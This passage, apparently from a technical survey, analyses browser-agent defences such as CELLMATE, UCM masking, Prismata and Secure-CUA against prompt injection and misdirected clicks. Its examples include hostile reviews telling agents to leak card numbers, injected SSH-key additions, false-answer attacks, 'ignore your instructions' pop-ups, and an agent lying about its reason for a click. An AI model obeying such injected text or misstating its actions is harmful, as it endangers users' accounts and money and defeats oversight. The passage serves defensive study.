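5. CELLMATE builds a lookup table. A request for the cart page goes through, while a PlaceOrder request triggers the function.
6. The agent opens the checkout page. A script that CELLMATE has added to the page reads the total, 60, and sends it to the extension, which stores it. The script reports any later changes too.
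7. The agent clicks the order button. The extension intercepts the request, runs the function with 60 and 50, and blocks the order.

The extension needs the stored value because the order request contains only item IDs, and the checkout page is gone by the time the browser sends it. This complicates Meng and colleagues' main argument for checking requests, which is that requests have a clear meaning. In their leading example, the request shows that the agent is placing an order but not how much it will cost. The argument works better for creating an access token on GitLab, where the request contains the new token's permissions.

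The Amazon limit therefore still depends on the page and shares a weakness with AC4A's page selectors. The selector in the example takes the total from the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a discount line above the total, the fourth line might show the tax, and CELLMATE could approve an order of several hundred dollars because the tax was under $50.

The total can also be out of date. Suppose the user has also let the agent change the cart, which contains one 30-dollar kettle. The agent raises the quantity to two and orders at once. If the page still shows 30 dollars, CELLMATE approves the order and Amazon charges 60. To prevent this, Meng and colleagues propose a "browser lockout", which blocks new actions until the previous one has taken full effect. Developers would have to specify which requests must finish first. The lockout wouldn't help if someone other than the agent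 changed the cart, for example if the user's partner added something from a phone.

Even with a correct total, the limit applies to each order separately. An attacker could have the agent check out two 49-dollar carts, and both would pass. Meng and colleagues plan to add policies that take earlier actions into account, such as "only once". The policy also doesn't check what is in the cart, so a hijacked agent could spend the user's 49 dollars on something else.

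### Requests that don't fit the map

Some applications keep a connection called a *WebSocket* open and exchange messages over it instead of sending each action as a separate request. Collaborative editors such as Google Docs and Figma may send all their changes this way. The messages are often in private binary formats, and one message can combine several actions, so an outside program can't easily tell what they do. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages, so an agent with permission only to read a document in such an editor might be able to delete its contents.

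If an application uses ordinary requests, checking them makes a browser agent much like an API agent. This is better than relying on selectors, but it has the same difficulties as mapping API calls. For example, a request that names a date in June can return events from July.

### What happens to an unlisted request

Meng and colleagues describe CELLMATE's default in two ways that seem to conflict. In their GitLab example, a user lets the agent comment on an issue, and CELLMATE blocks "all other security-relevant actions by default". But they also write that CELLMATE "falls back to the status quo" when a sitemap is incomplete or incorrect.

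The two statements are consistent because the sitemap defines which actions count as security-relevant. According to the paper, enforcement doesn't affect requests outside the sitemap. The sitemap and the rules on which sites an agent may contact together give four cases.

| Request | What CELLMATE does |
|---|---|
| To a site that neither the user nor a developer has approved | Blocks it |
| On an approved site, listed, and covered by a selected policy | Follows the policy |
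| On an approved site and listed, but not covered by a selected policy | Blocks it |
| On an approved site but not listed | **Allows it** |

CELLMATE denies listed requests by default and allows all other requests on the site by default. Suppose GitLab's developers list the request that creates an access token but forget the one that adds an SSH key. An attacker then posts a comment on GitLab that tricks the agent into adding the attacker's key, which may give the attacker access to the user's private code. In the coverage condition, T(c) contains the new key but R(c) is empty, so the request goes through even if the user allowed only comments.

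The default is practical because loading a single page can involve dozens of requests for images, scripts and fonts. Under the opposite default, a site would stop working if its developers forgot one of them. AC4A leaves unmatched page elements visible for much the same reason. The drawback in both cases is that users are unlikely to notice an omission.

Meng and colleagues argue that an incomplete sitemap introduces no new security risks, since the agent could have made the same request without CELLMATE. As with AC4A, this holds only if users don't feel protected enough to give agents access to accounts they would otherwise have kept off-limits.

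Software could help make sitemaps complete. Some web frameworks already generate API documentation from an application's code, and Meng and colleagues suggest generating sitemaps the same way. If a tool listed every address the server accepts, blocking all others would be much safer. Someone would still have to decide what each address does, but forgetting one would then cause a visible failure.

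### The evaluation

Meng and colleagues argue that the maximum success rate of prompt injection attacks can be calculated in advance, because CELLMATE's decision on each action is fixed once a policy is in place. They say this rate depends on how finely developers have divided the policies and how accurately the language model selects them and fills in the limits. But it also depends on whether the sitemap is complete, because an attack that uses an unlisted request on an approved site can succeed even if the policy is narrow and the model chose it correctly.

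To measure how often real sitemaps leave something out of R(c), one could record every request in GitLab's web interface that changes something, and count the ones missing from a sitemap written by GitLab's own developers. The developers could easily miss a few, since Meng and colleagues put a sitemap for GitLab's full API at about 200 entries. Running attacks against a correct, handmade sitemap would be less informative, because even if CELLMATE blocked them all, the result would show only that it refuses an action when R(c) lies outside the grant.

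CELLMATE slowed browsing by 7.25% to 15% in a test of eleven automated navigation steps on GitLab. The steps took 13.93 seconds on average without it, 14.94 seconds with 100 entries in the lookup table and 16.02 seconds with 300.

They also tested whether three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could each choose the right policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. In every category, each model chose exactly the right set of policies for more than 94% of the tasks. Some errors came from confusing a wishlist with a shopping cart. The models did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a quantity, with Gemini getting only 81% of 32 shopping tasks right.

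All three models got all 32 right when given extra notes about how shopping sites work. However, the researchers wrote these notes after studying the models' errors and appear to have retested them on the same tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. They also wrote the policies to fit the tasks, and revised both when the people labelling the answers disagreed. A real shop's policies won't match its customers' requests as closely. Users can still correct a badly chosen policy in the confirmation dialog, but hardly any user could spot a missing sitemap entry.

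### Will developers write sitemaps?

Meng and colleagues expect developers to supply sitemaps because developers know their own applications and want to protect their users. They compare writing a sitemap to writing API documentation. They also say that people outside the development team would struggle to write one, because they often can't tell what a request means.

By contrast, the system in Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) works out what each page element can do from information the browser already has. Iqbal chose not to rely on descriptions written by websites because sites adopt even established security mechanisms slowly and incompletely. His example is Content Security Policy, a standard that lets a site specify which scripts a page may run.

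Meng and colleagues make a similar argument for not relying on websites to offer tools through MCP. They call this a large change that is unlikely to happen soon, and note that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. A sitemap is less work than a set of tools for agents, but it needs the same cooperation from every site. Without a sitemap, CELLMATE can still limit which sites an agent visits, but not what it does on them.

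### Safe requests

An HTTP request's method already gives a rough indication of whether the request will change anything on the server, on every site and without extra work by developers. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as *safe* if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server (section 9.2.1). Safe methods include GET, which a browser uses to open a link, but not POST or DELETE.

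A permission layer could apply this rule to unlisted requests, allowing GET and refusing POST. This would stop an agent from using the forgotten request that adds an SSH key, but it would also block some harmless requests, such as searches that a site sends by POST.

But the rule describes only what the client asks for. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, says that a server may still keep logs or statistics when it receives a safe request. The company's notes tool that recorded every search could do so and still comply with the standard. A GET request can also leak a secret without changing anything, because its address can carry private data to whoever runs the server.

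Some sites go further and let a GET request delete things. In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Two days later, 37signals, which made the web applications Basecamp and Backpack, published a warning titled *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). A few users had reported that their Backpack pages were disappearing, and 37signals found that the Accelerator was following every link on a page, including the ones for deleting things.

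Backpack used a small script to ask "Are you sure?" when someone clicked a delete link. The Accelerator fetched the link's address without clicking it, so the question never appeared. An agent that gets around one of AC4A's overlays uses the same weakness, because the check runs only on a click and the server also acts on requests sent without one.

Hicks (2005), in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported the complaints the same day and interviewed both companies. Marissa Mayer of Google first said that most such reports seemed unsubstantiated. After hearing about 37signals, she said that some sites might not be following the standard. She also said that the Accelerator skipped any address with a question mark, because links that perform an action usually contain one. This was another rough guide to what a link does, and the Accelerator could still have followed a delete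 link without a question mark. 37signals president Jason Fried admitted that deletion should technically use a button instead of a link, but argued that Google had to deal with the many sites that didn't follow the standard.

The evidence that the Accelerator deleted data is good but not conclusive, because it rests mainly on 37signals' own diagnosis. Gruber (2005) spread the story on his blog that day, but he was quoting Fried. One commenter on 37signals' post said the Accelerator had deleted sales leads from his company's database. Another tested it on pages with delete links and lost nothing, and a third could only get it to fetch links he had specially marked. Others pointed to a separate fault that showed people pages meant for other users, and one suggested that this might explain the deletions. But Hicks also spoke to a programmer whose email service kept signing him out, apparently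 because the Accelerator was fetching the "sign out" link, which fits 37signals' explanation well. Bicking reports in *Google at it again* that a later version followed delete and logout links again.

Much of the argument in 2005 was about blame. Under the standard of the time, GET "should not" do anything except retrieve data, and Bicking replied in *Breaking the Web We Have* that "shouldn't" doesn't mean "can't". For a permission layer, it hardly matters who was right, because the user's pages are gone either way.

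David Heinemeier Hansson, in a comment under 37signals' post, explained why so many developers had ignored the rule. Search engines follow links automatically, but they couldn't log in, so developers assumed that only people would reach the links behind a login. Like the Accelerator, browser agents make that assumption false. The Accelerator marked its requests with a header, so 37signals could block them within half an hour of finding the cause. Browser agents are harder for a site to recognise because their requests generally look the same as the user's.

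An agent is less likely than the Accelerator to try every link on a page, but a prompt injection could send it to one that deletes something. Allowing unlisted GET requests and refusing unlisted POST requests would still be safer than CELLMATE's current default, because it would block actions that were mistakenly left out of the sitemap, on sites that follow the standard. It would not limit what an agent reads. A request for July's events counts as safe under the standard, so if the sitemap doesn't list it, an agent with permission only for June could still make it.

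## Telling the application's own content from other people's

The permission layers described so far limit what an agent can do once a hostile page has misled it. A layer can also keep hostile text from reaching the agent, but this requires identifying who wrote each part of a page rather than which data it shows.

On a shop's page for a kettle, the shop writes the product name, the price, the "Add to cart" button and the link to the account settings. Customers write the reviews, and an outside company supplies the advertisement. A customer could write a review that praises the kettle and then instructs any AI agent reading it to post the user's saved card number as a reply. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. The same-origin policy doesn't stop it, because the review and the reply form are on the same site.

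Web pages commonly mix the application's own content with other people's. Iqbal cites a finding that third parties appear on 92% of web pages. He also reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have led working agents to leak login codes and card numbers.

### An honest owner

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) assume that a site's owner is honest, meaning that "the owner does not place adversarial content in regions they control." Anything outside those regions may be hostile. They also assume that an attacker can dictate the output of any language model that reads the attacker's text.

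This requires less of the shop than AC4A does. The shop doesn't have to describe what its buttons do or which data they affect; it only has to refrain from attacking its own customers' agents. Nikolić and colleagues argue that no defence of this kind could make an outright malicious site safe to visit. They also note that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reasons not to attack their visitors. A browser could keep a list of trusted sites and use weaker defences elsewhere.

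Calling an application "honest" still leaves a grey area. A shop might write "AI agents should recommend the five-year warranty" in its own product description. This is both an instruction to the agent and ordinary sales talk, and a defence that trusts the shop's text will let it through.

The defence also has to identify which parts of the page the owner controls. Nikolić and colleagues treat content as untrusted if the owner can't vouch for it, which includes listings the owner has collected from elsewhere. Seip and colleagues call a region user-generated if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays. By that test, the time on a post is user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it isn't.

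The defence must hide every part of the page that someone other than the owner can influence. This is the coverage condition applied to authorship. On a shop's page, missing a review can let an attacker's text reach the agent, while hiding the shop's own price only makes the agent less useful.

### Placeholders and fixed answers

Nikolić and colleagues call their defence Untrusted Content Masking (UCM). It works best with an *active* honest owner, who marks the untrusted parts of each page. On the kettle page, the shop's developers would add the attribute `data-untrusted="true"` to the reviews and the advertisement. A script in the browser replaces each marked part with a placeholder such as "id: review:2", including reviews that load later. The agent still sees the layout, the price and the button, but not the text of the reviews or the advertisement.

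That is enough for "Put the kettle in my cart". For "Buy the kettle if most reviews are positive", the agent needs information from the reviews, so it sends questions to a second, isolated language model. Each question names a placeholder and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list. The isolated model reads the review but can't click anything, and the agent receives its answer only if it fits the chosen type. A yes-or-no answer, for example, can't carry an instruction to post a card number. UCM also allows only five questions about each element and ten options in a list, which makes it hard for the agent to reconstruct hidden text letter by letter.

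Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM on ten websites they had built, including a shop, a bank, a calendar and a forum. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required information from untrusted content. Agents using three models completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The typical task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with UCM, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

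These results show that an agent can work well behind accurate masks. The researchers had labelled every element themselves, so they didn't test how hard it is to make the masks accurate.

In a more realistic test, the researchers ran 41 kinds of task on the real GitLab software, again with labels they had written by hand. The agents completed most of them but gave up on four that required free text, such as the names of a project's top contributors. UCM then offered a fallback that lets the isolated model return text if the user approves it first. With it, the agents did as well as unprotected ones, but the user has to notice if a proposed answer contains an instruction.

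Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results for UCM in *SPIDES*, which compared it with their own defence on 28 linked websites. On the 41 tasks whose steps didn't depend on untrusted or private content, agents with UCM completed 34% to 57%, depending on the model, while unprotected agents completed 53% to 88%. The researchers ran UCM without the user-approval fallback, which probably explains part of the gap. They also have an interest in their own system doing better, although Zverev worked on both systems.

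### False answers of the right type

An attacker can still make the isolated model give a false answer. Suppose a review of the kettle contains a complaint that it leaks and an instruction for any model to call the review positive. UCM asks about each review separately, so the instruction corrupts only one answer, and an attacker would need many such reviews to change the overall result.

The risk is greater when the agent has to pick one item. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a GitLab project called "dotfiles". UCM hides the project names from the agent, so it queries an isolated model about each project in turn and takes the first one that gets a "yes". If the name of an attacker's project tricks the model into returning "yes", the agent invites Marko to that project. The researchers suggest querying the model about all the projects at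 once and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

Zverev and colleagues tested six false-data attacks with five models. Against UCM, these attacks succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, while none of the 50 attacks that used injected instructions succeeded. Six attacks is a small sample, but Nikolić and colleagues themselves describe such attacks as a known limitation. UCM prevents the agent from following instructions in the review, but the agent can still act on false information in it.

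### One missing label

In an appendix, Nikolić and colleagues tested what happens when one label is wrong. They used twelve attacks from the WASP benchmark, with goals such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They hid each attack in the description of a GitLab issue and gave an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 a task that required reading that description. They then removed the description's label.

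| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% ± 8 |
| UCM with correct labels | 0% |
| UCM with one missing label | 6% ± 5 |

The researchers conclude that one wrong label leaves UCM roughly as effective as defences that offer no guarantee. With only twelve attacks, 17% is about two successes and 6% is less than one, so the differences are uncertain.

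Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text reaches the agent controls it completely. Under that assumption, a single missing label removes the guarantee, so the result is worse than 6%. The 6% measures how well Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these particular attacks after reading them, and a better attack could do much more damage. The researchers suggest that the warning about malicious content in UCM's instructions to the agent may have helped.

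On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site to cover all the untrusted regions. But a redesign can break these selectors, just as it can break AC4A's, and leave the reviews unlabeled, so the agent would then see them. A site's owner can avoid this by putting the label in the template that produces the reviews. Even then, anything without a label counts as trusted. SPIDES has the same default on sites the user trusts, but SA-CUA does not.

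Owners may also have reasons to leave out a label. The shop earns money from its advertisement, and labelling the advertisement hides it from agents.

Google has begun to ask owners for similar labels. Chrome is testing WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Google Chrome (2026) advises site owners to consider adding `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns user-generated content or data from outside. In separate advice for agent developers, Google Chrome (2026) recommends setting such output apart, for example by encoding it, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This is weaker than masking, because the model still reads the text and may follow it. Like MCP's hints, the label applies to a whole tool, so a tool that returns the kettle's price along with its reviews has one label for both. Owners don't have to use any of this, since the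 Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is only a draft and isn't on track to become a web standard.

### Labels from a model that can't read the page

Most owners haven't labelled anything. Nikolić and colleagues call these owners *passive* and have a language model infer the labels. If the model read the whole page, someone could write a review telling it that the review was trustworthy. Their software therefore removes the text first and replaces links and image names with neutral markers. The model receives a paragraph's length and class, such as "review-text", but not its words. It then writes selectors for the parts that look untrusted, and the software prompts it twice more for any it missed.

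The researchers compared these selectors with their own on three sites. They counted types of element, such as all the usernames on a page, instead of individual elements. The percentages in the table follow from their averages.

| Site | Untrusted types left visible | Trusted types among those hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| Reddit | 0% | 0.7% |
| GitLab | 10.5% | 21.0% |

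Nikolić and colleagues describe the share of missed types as low, which is fair for an automatic method, but it is still too high for a guarantee. On GitLab, about one in ten types of untrusted content stayed visible, and an attacker needs only one that can hold an instruction.

### The path to a button

Prismata doesn't need labels from the owner either. It also relies on a language model, but it lets the model read text and limits which parts of the page the model sees at once. Villa and Tan start from the fact that every button has a path in the DOM, from the root of the page through each enclosing element to the button. On the kettle page, three of these paths might be:

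- page → product box → "Add to cart"
- page → header → "Account settings"
- page → section headed "Reviews" → review card → "Reply"

The first two paths don't include the text of the malicious review, so a model given only those paths can judge the buttons without reading it.

Each time the agent looks at a page, Prismata does the following:

1. A language model that sees only the user's task decides which kinds of author the task requires: the site's developers, its users, businesses that sell through it, or outside companies such as advertisers.
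2. For each control, a model sees the task and the path to that control, and decides whether the task needs it. Villa and Tan call this the *action gate*. For "Buy the kettle", it should allow "Add to cart" and refuse "Account settings".
3. Another check works down from the root and decides who wrote each element. It sees the element and everything above it, but nothing beside or below it. When it reaches the heading "Reviews", it marks the whole section as user content before it has read a single review.
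4. Each element gets the lower of the permissions from steps 2 and 3. Ordinary code then removes content the task doesn't need, makes the remaining outside content read-only, and rejects any action on an element without sufficient permission.

Step 3 adapts K. J. Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. The label that the check gives an element is final, and nothing inside the element can have more privilege than the element itself. A review written to look like a message from the shop therefore gains no extra privilege.

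The same rule can block legitimate work. Suppose the kettle comes from an outside seller and the shop puts "Add to cart" inside the seller's listing. If the check marks the listing as the seller's content, the button becomes read-only too and the agent can't buy the kettle.

### Three cases

Villa and Tan's security argument depends on where the attacker's text is in relation to the control the attacker wants the agent to use.

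| Attacker's text | Example on the kettle page | Can it influence the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the path to the control | A review tells the agent to open the account settings | No, because the action gate never sees the review |
| On the path, after a warning sign | A "Message" button is in a box labelled with a customer's chosen name, inside an element with the class "user-profile" | No, because the check restricts the box before it reads the name |
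| On the path, without a warning sign | The same box, but nothing above it indicates user content | Yes |

In the first two cases, at least one of the two checks doesn't use the attacker's text. The element gets the lower of the two permissions, so a mistake by the other check can't raise the element's permission. In the third case, a customer could choose a name that causes both checks to allow the button.

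Villa and Tan surveyed real web pages to find out how common the third case is. They report more than 1,500 sites in their introduction but 2,832 domains and 5,664 pages in their description of the method. Half the pages came from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, and half from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Language models identified 90,408 untrusted items on these pages. Only 1,086 of them (1.2%) were on the path to something an agent could click or fill in, and just 94 (about 0.1%) were on such a path with no warning sign before them.

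Of these 94 controls, 79 were ordinary links. Villa and Tan consider these harmless on sites that follow the rule that opening a link mustn't change anything. Excluding them leaves 15 cases, or 0.017%. The 0.1% figure is safer because some sites break that rule, as Backpack did.

The percentages also look small partly because a page can contain many untrusted items. If the 94 cases were all on different pages, about one page in 60 would contain a case. That would matter to an agent that visits hundreds of pages, although many of these controls may do nothing an attacker would want.

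A model can still mislabel a page's elements even if it never sees the attacker's text. Villa and Tan had an expert label 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page, and compared the results with those of six models. Of the elements that the most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, allowed, the expert would have blocked only 1.3%, which would be about four on a page with 300 allowed elements. The model also blocked 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed.

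### How well Prismata worked

Villa and Tan tested Prismata with an agent that used GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites. The attacks were pop-ups designed to get the agent to click on them. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
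|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The drop from 85.5% to 0.7% is large. Without an attack, the agent completed 3.3 percentage points fewer tasks, a moderate loss of about one in nine of those it would otherwise have finished.

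But a pop-up from an outside company is fairly easy to defend against, because few tasks require advertising and Prismata can remove it entirely. A review that the agent needs to read would be a harder test. Villa and Tan also ran attacks from WASP, but these succeeded in only one of 42 full runs even without Prismata, so they provide little evidence about the defence. Attacks adapted to Prismata were more informative, succeeding in 65% to 100% of runs without it and in none with it, though on only 20 tasks.

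On the 20 tasks, Prismata's labelling raised the cost of the language models from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused earlier labels wherever it could. The total time spent on model requests rose to about two and a half times the original, although some requests ran in parallel.

### What a mistake costs

UCM gets its labels from the owner, who knows which parts of the kettle page customers can write. A labeling mistake affects every visitor's agent, but the owner can correct it for all of them with one fix. Prismata works on sites whose owners have added no labels, but its models may make new mistakes on any page.

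Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the kettle and each defence misclassifies the malicious review as the shop's own text. The agent then reads the review under either defence. Nothing else in UCM stops it from opening the account settings or posting a reply containing the card number. Prismata's action gate checks the controls separately. If the gate has correctly blocked the settings and the reply form, a hijacked agent can misuse only the controls it needs for the purchase, for example by ordering ten kettles.

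The advantage reverses when the labels are correct and the user wants the agent to consider the reviews. UCM keeps their text hidden and passes on only fixed answers. Prismata shows them to the agent as read-only text, so the malicious review still reaches it. Villa and Tan leave out attacks that stay within what the task allows, such as fake reviews that persuade an agent to choose one product over another.

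For a purchase, the two defences would work well together. UCM's placeholders would keep the agent from following instructions in the review, and Prismata's action gate would limit the damage if a label was missing.

### Scripts that run as the shop's own code

Neither defence covers *cross-site scripting*. If the shop's software displays a review without cleaning it up first, the review can contain a program that the visitor's browser runs as the shop's own code. The program could remove the `data-untrusted` label from the review or copy the attacker's instruction into the product description. UCM would then show the instruction to the agent as the shop's own text. The program could also add a false heading above "Account settings", which would put the attacker's text on the path that Prismata's action gate reads.

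Nikolić and colleagues make the site responsible for preventing such bugs "under the honest-owner assumption". But an honest shop can still have a bug in its review software, so the defence also needs the owner to be competent, which the word "honest" doesn't suggest. Villa and Tan are more explicit, assuming that the site cleans up what users submit, isolates advertisements and restricts which scripts can run.

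The shop may also run code it didn't write. Many sites load scripts from other companies, for instance to count visitors or provide a chat window. Unless the shop isolates these scripts, the browser gives them the same power over the page as the shop's own. Iqbal reports that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 third parties. Not all of them supply scripts with this power, but an attacker who takes over one that does can change the page for every visitor.

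It is reasonable to leave these attacks to other defences, because they also threaten people who shop without an agent and web developers have worked on them for decades. Zverev and colleagues treat them as a separate problem for the same reason, while acknowledging that they would undermine SPIDES. But leaving them out means the user still has to trust the shop to write secure code and choose secure suppliers, even though they no longer have to trust the customers who write reviews.

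## Whether a click reaches the element that was checked

An agent can press the wrong button even with an accurate map and correct labels. An agent that works from screenshots usually gives a position, such as 450 pixels from the left edge and 320 from the top, instead of naming an element. The click goes to whatever is at that position when it arrives.

### The compiler and the billing file

Security engineers call a program that uses its authority on the wrong object a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because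 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. He argues for *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and couldn't direct the output to the billing file without a capability for it.

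A click specifies a position rather than an element, and its authority comes from the user's logged-in session, which covers every control on the page.

### Meaning one button and clicking another

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that work from screenshots. A *visual confused deputy* event occurs when a click lands on a different element from the one the model meant to click. The paper gives three causes.

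The model may misjudge the element's position even when there is no attacker. Turning "the Save button" into coordinates is a separate skill, which researchers call *visual grounding*.

Software between the screen and the model may alter the image the model receives. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a compromised agent program made a routine button and a button for resetting credentials appear swapped, so a click aimed at the routine button opened the reset dialog. The demonstration didn't include a language model, so it shows only what would happen if a model acted on the altered image.

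The screen may also change between the moment the model looks and the moment it clicks.

A permission layer in the browser can look up which element is at the clicked position, whatever the model believes is there. SA-CUA refuses clicks in masked regions, and CELLMATE checks the request that a click produces. Either can stop a stray click from doing something the user hasn't allowed, as long as its rules cover that action. Liu and colleagues argue that access control can't help, because a pair of coordinates means nothing without the screenshot, but this applies to rules about tool names and arguments, not to checks made in the browser.

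Neither can tell apart two actions that the user has allowed. An agent with write permission for 29 June may delete an event by mistake when trying to save it. AC4A classes both actions as writes, so the permission check would pass.

### How often clicks miss

Liu and colleagues say that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). *OSWorld-MCP* measured how many of 361 desktop software tasks agents completed, not where their clicks landed. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks when allowed up to 50 steps, so 56.7% is probably the share it failed. An agent can fail a task even if every click lands correctly, for example because it chose a bad plan. Liu and colleagues also use the figure to argue that an attack would be indistinguishable from ordinary misclicks, and that argument is much weaker without it.

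The paper cites better evidence from ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding directly on screenshots of professional software. GPT-4o found the right element 0.8% of the time, the specialised model OS-Atlas 18.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 43.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The scores also don't support the paper's claim that grounding errors are a persistent weakness, since the best of the three models scored more than fifty times as high as GPT-4o.

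In the more recent *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), undefended agents using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 55.12% of a set of web tasks on average. This completion rate can't be converted into a rate of missed clicks either.

Even rare misses become likely over a long task. If an agent hit the right element 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would miss at least once in about 40% of 50-click tasks. Many of those misses would do no harm, but the agent can't control which ones are harmless.

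### A second check on each click

Liu and colleagues propose a check that runs outside the agent. It compares the part of the screenshot around the click with reference pictures of permitted and restricted controls. It also compares the agent's stated reason for the click with descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. If either comparison indicates a restricted control or action, the check blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

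The researchers simulated one correct click and three misses on each of 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. The best version blocked 87.4% of the misses and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. At those rates, it would let through about one miss in eight and block about two correct clicks in a task that needs 20.

Another test used 20 cases in which identical grey buttons, such as "Send", served either harmless or harmful purposes. The picture comparison caught none of the harmful clicks, and the text comparison caught all of them. But the agent's stated reasons in this test revealed the harm, for instance by mentioning stolen keys. An agent that attached the keys and claimed to be sending a weekly report would probably pass, so the text comparison relies on the honesty of an agent that the researchers otherwise treat as untrusted.

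A third test used 13 scenarios from the OS-Harm benchmark. The check blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six harmless ones. Liu and colleagues count only one of the seven as a real mismatch between intention and target, and say the check caught the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

The check could catch a stray click on "Delete" if the reference pictures listed that button as restricted, but then it would also block the agent when the user wanted something deleted. The check also needs its own copy of the screen, since a picture from a compromised agent program could contain the same false buttons. The researchers don't claim that the check protects against changes to the screen between looking and clicking.

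### The seconds before the click

An agent takes a screenshot, sends it to a model and waits for the answer before it clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) puts the delay between screenshot and click at more than three seconds. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) note that agents generally didn't check the screen again before acting. Garfinkel found the same weakness in how Janus handled file paths.

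*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change on web pages. Elements can appear, move or cover one another, so the click goes to a different control. The data can change while the button stays where it was. Something can also expire, such as a one-time code. An attacker can cause these changes, but pages also change by themselves as late-loading parts and third-party components arrive.

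Changes in data are the hardest to detect by looking at the target. As with CELLMATE's spending limit, if the user's partner has just added a second kettle to the cart from a phone, the agent clicks the right button but still buys too much.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes a fresh screenshot immediately before each action, and stopping if the screen has changed in a way that normal use wouldn't explain. This sounds simple, but each way of comparing the two states has a weakness:

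- Comparing the whole picture catches large overlays, but a small animation can cause a false alarm.
- Comparing only the area around the click misses overlays elsewhere.
- Comparing the lists of open windows catches new windows, but misses a hidden one that was already open.

The proposed defence combines several comparisons. An extra delay of under half a second would be acceptable, given how long the agent already waits for its model to respond.

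Taking a second screenshot makes the gap much shorter but doesn't close it, because the screen can still change before the click. It also can't show a change that has happened only on the server, such as the second kettle. The shop could deal with that by having the order request include the total the agent saw, and refusing the order if the total has changed.

### Choosing the action before reading the review

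Choudhary and colleagues' Secure-CUA system protects both the choice of an action and the search for its target. In their example, Bob runs an online shop and asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page also has a Title field and an advertisement. An instruction in the review could persuade the agent to choose the Title field. Or the agent could correctly choose Description, but a misleading advertisement could make it click inside Title.

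*Generation integrity* concerns the choice. Let i be the user's instruction, h the history of earlier steps, t the trusted part of the page and u the untrusted part. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is:

generate(i, h, t, u) = act(t, extract(u))

Here, *extract* takes particular values from the untrusted part, such as the text of the review, and *act* determines how the agent may use them. The system must fix both functions before it reads u, and the equation must hold whatever an attacker has put in u. For Bob's task, *act* always returns "type this text into the Description field", so the review can affect the text the agent types but not which field it types into.

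*Grounding integrity* concerns the location. If a is the chosen action and d is the element it describes, then:

target(ground(a, t, u)) = target(ground(a, t)) = d

Untrusted content must not affect which element receives the action, and that element must be the one the action describes. Choudhary and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold at every step, and nothing bypasses the system, untrusted content can influence a whole run only in the permitted ways.

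For each action, Secure-CUA goes through these steps:

1. A browser extension masks the untrusted parts of the page, using handwritten rules.
2. A language model that sees only the masked page writes a short program for the next action. This program is called an *action transaction*.
3. An interpreter runs the program. If the program asks about a masked region, a separate model reads that region and answers.
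4. Another model finds the target on the masked page, without seeing the answer.
5. The system checks that the target is suitable and that the page hasn't changed, then fills in the answer and carries out the action.

If the review is under mask number 7, Bob's program could be:

```
text = query(7, "What does this review say?", str)
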